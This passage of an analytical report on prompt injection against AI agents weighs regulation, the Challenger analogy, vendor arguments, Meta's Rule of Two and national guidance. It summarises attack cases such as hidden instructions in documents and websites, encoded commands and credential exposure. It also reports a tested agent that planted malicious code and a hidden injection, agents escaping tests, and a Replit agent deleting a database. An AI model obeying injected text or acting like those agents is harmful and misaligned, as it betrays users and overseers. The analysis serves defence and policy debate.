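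More plausibly, the Act treats the model's general weakness as a risk that the manufacturer has to assess and limit, and a known way for that weakness to cause harm as the vulnerability. Under this reading, OpenHands' loading of images from any server would be a known exploitable vulnerability once Rehberger had reported it, but the chance that its model might follow instructions in a stranger's text would not be a vulnerability by itself. The Act also requires secure default settings and measures to limit the damage from an incident, and sandboxes and restricted network access would fit those requirements better than a warning to the user.

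Copilot for Word is a difficult case even on this reading. Microsoft had confirmed Måløy's attack, so it knew of a specific way the product could cause harm. But the attack relies largely on Copilot reading and writing documents, which is the product's purpose. A regulator could reasonably require Microsoft to remove hidden text before Copilot reads a document, but requiring that no document ever mislead Copilot would effectively ban the product.

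A vendor can now close a vulnerability report by citing its own threat model. From December 2027, the Act would let a national authority reject the vendor's risk assessment and order it to correct or withdraw the product. Products on the market before that date are exempt from the main requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because their makers often add new capabilities.

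Manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. Many of the 96 companies without a public channel will have to create one if they supply covered products in the EU. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish information about the flaw it fixes, including how users can identify affected products. That would require something close to the advisories that Guan's three vendors did not publish, though not necessarily a CVE. The Act does not give researchers a safe harbour or set a date after which they may publish, so both will still depend on each vendor's terms.

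## Arguments over releasing agents before prompt injection is solved

Until the Act's main requirements apply, vendors largely decide for themselves whether an agent is safe enough to sell. Rehberger, Schneier and Willison have criticised companies for building products with a weakness that nobody knows how to fix. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that agents are useful now and are becoming harder to attack. Meta and several national cyber agencies accept releasing an agent if it can do only limited damage when misled.

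### The comparison with the Challenger disaster

Rehberger's essay on the "normalization of deviance", which Willison discussed in December 2025, takes its title from a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her work on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Wright's *Normalization of Deviance* (2025) describes how NASA officials repeatedly approved flights despite a known fault in the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets.

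In Vaughan's account, engineers found after early flights that hot gas had damaged the seals, studied the damage and concluded that the seals still had a safety margin. When they later found similar damage, they accepted it because it was within their experience, and each safe return made a little more damage seem normal. Vaughan did not think that managers had simply ignored a danger.

Rehberger thinks AI companies are doing the same. They let a model's unreliable output trigger real actions, usually nothing goes wrong, and they gradually drop human checks. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Rehberger writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

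The space shuttle's record shows why it is a mistake to infer safety from a run of successes. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If every flight had a 1% chance of disaster, the first 24 would all have succeeded about 79% of the time. So nobody could tell from those successes whether the risk was 1 in 100 or the 1 in 100,000 that some NASA managers believed in.

The comparison only partly fits Claude Code's auto mode, which went from preview to default in under five months, because Anthropic justified the change with test results, not just a lack of disasters. But Rehberger soon found an attack the tests had not covered.

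The shuttle analogy also fails in several ways, some of which favor the agents. People use agents far more often than NASA launched shuttles, and most mistakes are small enough to undo. A year without a disaster would be much stronger evidence of safety than the shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger if every failure were as visible as Challenger's, but someone whose agent leaks a file may never find out.

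In one respect, past success is even less reassuring for agents than it was for the space shuttle. Attackers adapt, unlike the cold weather that stiffened Challenger's O-rings on the morning of its launch. Criminals can wait until enough people have connected agents to their bank accounts, so a good record could end abruptly.

After the Challenger disaster, NASA grounded the shuttles, redesigned the faulty joint and resumed flights in September 1988. Nobody knows how to redesign a language model so that it reliably ignores hidden instructions, so a vendor that waited for a solution might wait indefinitely. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it weakens the argument for delaying releases. But vendors do know how to restrict what an agent can reach, and they could do so before release.

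It is also debatable whether vendors are deviating from a standard. NASA's engineers originally designed the joint on the assumption that gas would not damage the seals, whereas OpenAI never claimed to have solved prompt injection. Rehberger could answer that developers already had a standard, since they have known for decades not to let untrusted input act as a command.

His argument is hard to disprove because he can attribute a year without a disaster to luck and treat a disaster as confirmation. Testing it would require good data on how often attackers try and how often they succeed.

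### Schneier's claim and Willison's prediction

Schneier made a more absolute claim in August 2025, writing, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the problem affected any AI that might encounter untrusted training data or input, and that most developers were pretending it did not exist.

Schneier's complaint that developers pretend prompt injection isn't a problem now looks outdated, since OpenAI and Microsoft have both described the problem publicly. His central claim, that no agent is secure against it, is still true if "secure" means the kind of protection that parameterised queries give a database. He has since reported that Anthropic's Opus 5 resists injection much better than its rivals, which is consistent with his claim because Opus 5 still sometimes fails.

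His claim is less useful for deciding which agents are too dangerous to release, because it leaves out how much harm each one could do once misled. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, 2026) describes injection as only the first step of an operation that resembles a traditional malware campaign. If so, developers who can't prevent injection may still be able to stop a later step.

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted "a 'Challenger disaster' for coding agent security" within a year. The worst version he imagined was a worm that spread by prompt injection and added itself to the software packages its victims maintained. He included himself among the people who run coding agents "practically as root", giving the agents almost complete control of their computers, and who reassure themselves each time nothing goes wrong.

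Willison admitted that he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack every six months and that it had never happened. On 20 May he called Gemini Spark, Google's new personal agent, a possible candidate for the disaster "that we still haven't seen". He revisited some of his January predictions on a podcast in late July, but his post about the podcast doesn't assess this one.

As of late November 2026, the prediction does not appear to have come true. The attack on Cline came closest, because prompt injection led to an unauthorised release of a widely used package, but the release did little harm. A release that stole passwords might well have fulfilled the prediction.

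OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its own agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Those incidents were serious, but they were mainly failures to contain agents under test rather than outsiders hijacking agents.

Willison's earlier failed predictions are a good reason to doubt his timing, but they are weaker evidence about whether such an attack is possible. The Cline case suggests that it is.

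### Accepting some risk for a useful product

The simplest argument for release is that all useful software carries some risk. OpenAI relied on this when it compared prompt injection to scams, which people have never eliminated from email or the web. The NCSC took a similar view of workplace AI in September 2026, when it told organisations to aim to reduce risk rather than assume they could eliminate it, according to ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*.

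Sander Schulhoff, who ran an early prompt injection competition called HackAPrompt, explains in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* why the comparison with ordinary software is incomplete: "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." A developer who fixes an ordinary bug can be almost certain it is gone, but retraining a model against one attack almost certainly leaves it vulnerable to others.

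Yet Schulhoff does not conclude that companies should avoid AI, because he thinks prompt injection is no real concern in 99% of deployments, such as a chatbot without tools or an agent that runs code in a sandbox with no outside data. He gives no data for that figure, but he is right to distinguish these deployments from dangerous ones. His example of a dangerous deployment is an assistant that reads and sends email, the kind of agent vendors now promote.

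Users value these products. Willison wrote in January that he typed only a single-digit percentage of his code by hand. In December 2025 he used Anthropic's Chrome extension to find a forgotten setting in his Cloudflare account, which took under two minutes. He called this "a very positive experience" but remained deeply sceptical of browser agents and said he had watched the extension "like a hawk".

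Many people have given agents access to sensitive accounts and data. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a Menlo survey in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to email, 33% to web browsers, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts.

These figures show that people want the products, but not that they understand the risk. Few of the people surveyed would know what to watch for as Willison did, and even he lost much of the convenience by supervising the agent. The argument from user value is therefore strongest for tasks where a hijacked agent could do little harm, such as summarising public web pages.

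### Whether defences improve through use

OpenAI argues that public use makes an agent safer because the company can find new attacks across all its users and retrain the model against them. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension with 1,000 users in August 2025, it argued that internal tests could not reproduce the full variety of what people do and encounter on the web.

A study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology suggests that collecting more attacks doesn't always help. The researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026). PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

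The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new kinds of attack on both copies, using 40 tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded against the original model. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40, compared with 11 for the other copy. That difference could be chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups the team tried.

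The researchers think the attack tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model may have learned to resist those tricks thousands of times over without learning much about others. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

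If the variety of attacks used in training matters more than their number, a vendor's boast about how many it has trained on is less reassuring. That would also help the case for release, because attacks from outside the company could be especially valuable. However, a vendor can collect such attacks through a limited pilot or a bug bounty without exposing everyone, and public use teaches it only about the attacks it notices.

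There is little sign that coding agents become steadily more secure through use alone. Huang, in *Coding Agent Security*, lists eight incidents between April 2025 and June 2026 and is struck by how little the routes open to attackers narrowed. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. New products and features may explain some of this, because they give researchers new targets while vendors repair the old ones.

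### Stronger models with more to lose

There is better evidence that the models themselves have become more resistant to prompt injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in July 2026. Outside tests, including Irarrázaval's public challenge with an earlier Claude model, broadly support his claim.

Schulhoff objects that many tests use a fixed set of attacks written for other systems. In a study he worked on with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people and programs adapted their attacks to each defence, and the defences failed far more often than their developers had reported. He wants AI companies to stop using fixed sets of attacks when they report on safety.

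Salt Labs researchers tested hidden instructions on Manus, an agent that can read Gmail. Manus recognised a plain hidden instruction and warned the user. When the researchers disguised the instruction with an unusual encoding, Manus ran the code before warning the user, according to TechRadar. The flaw has since been fixed, but the warning had protected users only if Manus recognised the danger before acting.

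A lower success rate also doesn't guarantee less harm. If attacks become ten times less likely to work while attackers reach twenty times as many agents, the number of successful attacks doubles. Each one may also do more damage as users trust better models with more valuable accounts. Cherny's argument therefore supports replacing an old model with a new one more than it supports expanding what an agent can do.

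### Competition from less careful vendors

A vendor might also argue that if it waits, people will use a more dangerous product instead. Anthropic has long defended building advanced models by arguing that less safety-minded developers would otherwise lead the field. When it launched its Chrome extension, it called AI that uses browsers inevitable and noted that similar agents were already appearing.

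In its September briefing, the NCSC warned that employees turn to unapproved AI tools when official policy does not meet their needs. ITPro cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees said they had used such tools at work. An employer that bans every agent may therefore not know which ones its staff use anyway.

This is a good argument for offering a safer product, but not for releasing one with the same weaknesses as its rivals. Anthropic's extension had access to every website, and the University of Washington researchers singled it out for a warning. Moving early doesn't always bring a lasting advantage either. OpenAI announced the end of Atlas less than nine months after launching it.

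Roesner also blamed competition for the early releases, but did not find that explanation reassuring. If every vendor would prefer to wait but would fall behind by waiting alone, a rule that binds them all would solve the problem better than another release. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies in October 2026, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He was talking about agents that escape from tests, but the same principle could apply to prompt injection, though someone would still have to decide what counts as adequate control.

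### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta proposed limiting what agents can do until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three abilities in a single session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating with the outside world.

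The rule allows several designs for Dana, the office worker with the email assistant. The assistant could read mail from strangers and search her mailbox if it asked her before sending anything. An agent that researched suppliers on the open web could contact websites freely if it had no access to her files or accounts. Another could read her files and send messages on its own only if it never opened text from outsiders.

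The rule covers more cases than Willison's lethal trifecta because an agent can break it without sending data anywhere. For example, Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word combined an outsider's text, internal documents and the ability to change a report.

Developers can easily miscount the abilities, though, as the shared cache in Cline's workflows showed. Starting a new session may not remove the danger either if the agent keeps memories, because an attacker's text can enter in one session and affect the next.

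The most serious difficulty with the rule is its exception for supervised agents. Many of the products vendors most want to sell need all three abilities, so the rule would allow them only with human approval or another reliable check. Anthropic's study of paid testers suggests that routine approval would not be enough. An automatic check by ordinary code, like the guard Wu and colleagues built for email agents, would serve the rule's purpose better.

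### Advice from the national cyber agencies

Government agencies have also recommended conditions on the use of agents rather than a ban. In May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which recommends "never granting" agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access" and fitting agents into an organisation's existing security arrangements.

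In its own guidance that month, the NCSC accepted that agents could bring significant benefits, particularly for repetitive, well-understood and low-risk tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes its advice to "start small" and plan for failure. The agency also told organisations to consider how someone could manipulate the system and monitor it for unusual behaviour.

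On 20 August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice calling for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* reports that the NCSC warned organisations not to rely solely on an agent's built-in safeguards. This appears to be the NCSC's latest advice on deploying agents, with formal guidance still to come.

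The NCSC also tells organisations that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if they cannot follow what it does, monitor it or limit the damage, according to guidance quoted by DIGIT, a technology news site. The agency also wants a named person to answer for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives.

A sandboxed coding agent could pass this test, because an organisation's staff can limit its network access and record its commands. A browser agent logged in to an employee's accounts would probably fail, because its actions can look the same as the employee's. The test would rule out some products now on sale without requiring anyone to solve prompt injection.

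The agencies' advice is aimed mainly at organisations that deploy agents and is harder to use at home. Someone who connects an agent to a personal mailbox has no security team to monitor it and nobody else to hold accountable, so only the vendor can realistically set limits on the agent.

### Attacks recorded outside research

Whether these limits are enough depends partly on how often attackers use prompt injection. By late November 2026 there were several documented attempts, but none had caused losses on the scale Willison feared.

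The most direct evidence of attempted theft through websites came in July, when Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

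Another attempt came from an AI agent during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in late July. The institute was testing models on hacking tasks, with internet access and without their usual safety filters. Willison writes that the agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, mistook a real software project for part of its task and tried to add malicious code to it. It also hid an injection in a bug report to mislead any coding agent that read it. The institute said the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

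| Date | What happened | Reported by | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2026 | An injection exposed Cline's publishing credentials before an unauthorised release | Khan, Bargury and others | Unwanted software in about 4,000 downloads |
| February 2026 | Links planted recommendations in AI assistants' memories | Microsoft | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Websites urged agents to make cryptocurrency payments | Zscaler | Unclear |
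| July 2026 | An AI agent under test hid an injection in a public bug report | AI Security Institute | None known |
| October 2026 | An instruction file told coding agents to install malware | Forever Security | Stopped before serious damage, according to Forever |

The dates show when each attack took place or, for Microsoft, Zscaler and Forever, when it became known. The list is not complete, and its length depends on what counts as prompt injection. In June, for example, Willison reported that hackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. He thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, since the hackers hid nothing. But the chatbot misused its privileges for an outsider, and people lost control of their accounts.

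Other lists are too broad because they include incidents that are not evidence that criminals are using prompt injection. Huang's timeline of "real incidents" includes a Replit agent that deleted a customer's database in 2025 without any attacker, and a poisoned GitHub issue that appears to be Rehberger's test of Devin.

### Why the count is low

Attackers may have little need for prompt injection yet. Stolen passwords and phishing still work, and an injection succeeds only if the victim uses a suitable agent with the right access. Schulhoff attributed the lack of damaging attacks partly to agents not yet being widely used or very capable. Vendors have also closed many of the obvious routes for stealing data.

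Attacks may also go undetected. A hijacked agent acts with the user's credentials, so the theft of a file can look like ordinary work in a log. The most advanced attack Meged found on Claude Code Action left nothing in the logs. Even a discovered attack may be recorded under another name. Anyone counting attacks from security advisories, for example, would probably have missed the one on Cline.

The low number of reported attacks is good evidence that there has been no mass theft through prompt injection. If criminals were emptying thousands of bank accounts this way, victims would notice the missing money, and some investigators would trace it to an agent. Security companies also have a strong incentive to find and publicise such attacks. The low number is much weaker evidence about spying, because someone who copies a few documents through an executive's AI assistant may leave nothing for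 the victim to notice.

Vendors could reduce this uncertainty. OpenAI looks for attacks across its users, so it could publish how many attacks on real people it finds and how many succeed. The reports that the EU has required since September should help regulators, but the public may see little of them.

### Commercial interests on both sides

Many of the people who warn about prompt injection make money from protecting against it. Zscaler and Forever Security sell security products, as do the employers of several researchers in these disputes. Schulhoff describes a typical sale, though he calls his account somewhat speculative. A security firm tests a customer's model with automated attacks, which always find something because every current model is vulnerable. The firm then offers a second model that filters text, called a guardrail, and claims it catches nearly everything.

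He thinks guardrails mostly make customers overconfident. He sells training courses and security testing, and advises companies to hire or train people who understand the subject, so his criticism of rival products also serves his own business.

The vendors have far more money at stake in releasing agents. They choose which tests to commission and which results to publish, as Anthropic did with auto mode. Apparently neutral evidence of demand can also come from an interested party. Menlo Ventures, whose survey found that consumers were connecting agents to their accounts, invests in Anthropic.

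Commercial interests don't make the findings false, and a working demonstration is equally convincing whoever pays for it. Those interests matter more for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how common attacks are or how well a filter works. On those questions, admissions against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. OpenAI had no commercial reason to say that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Schulhoff had none to tell potential customers that most of them don't need protection from it.
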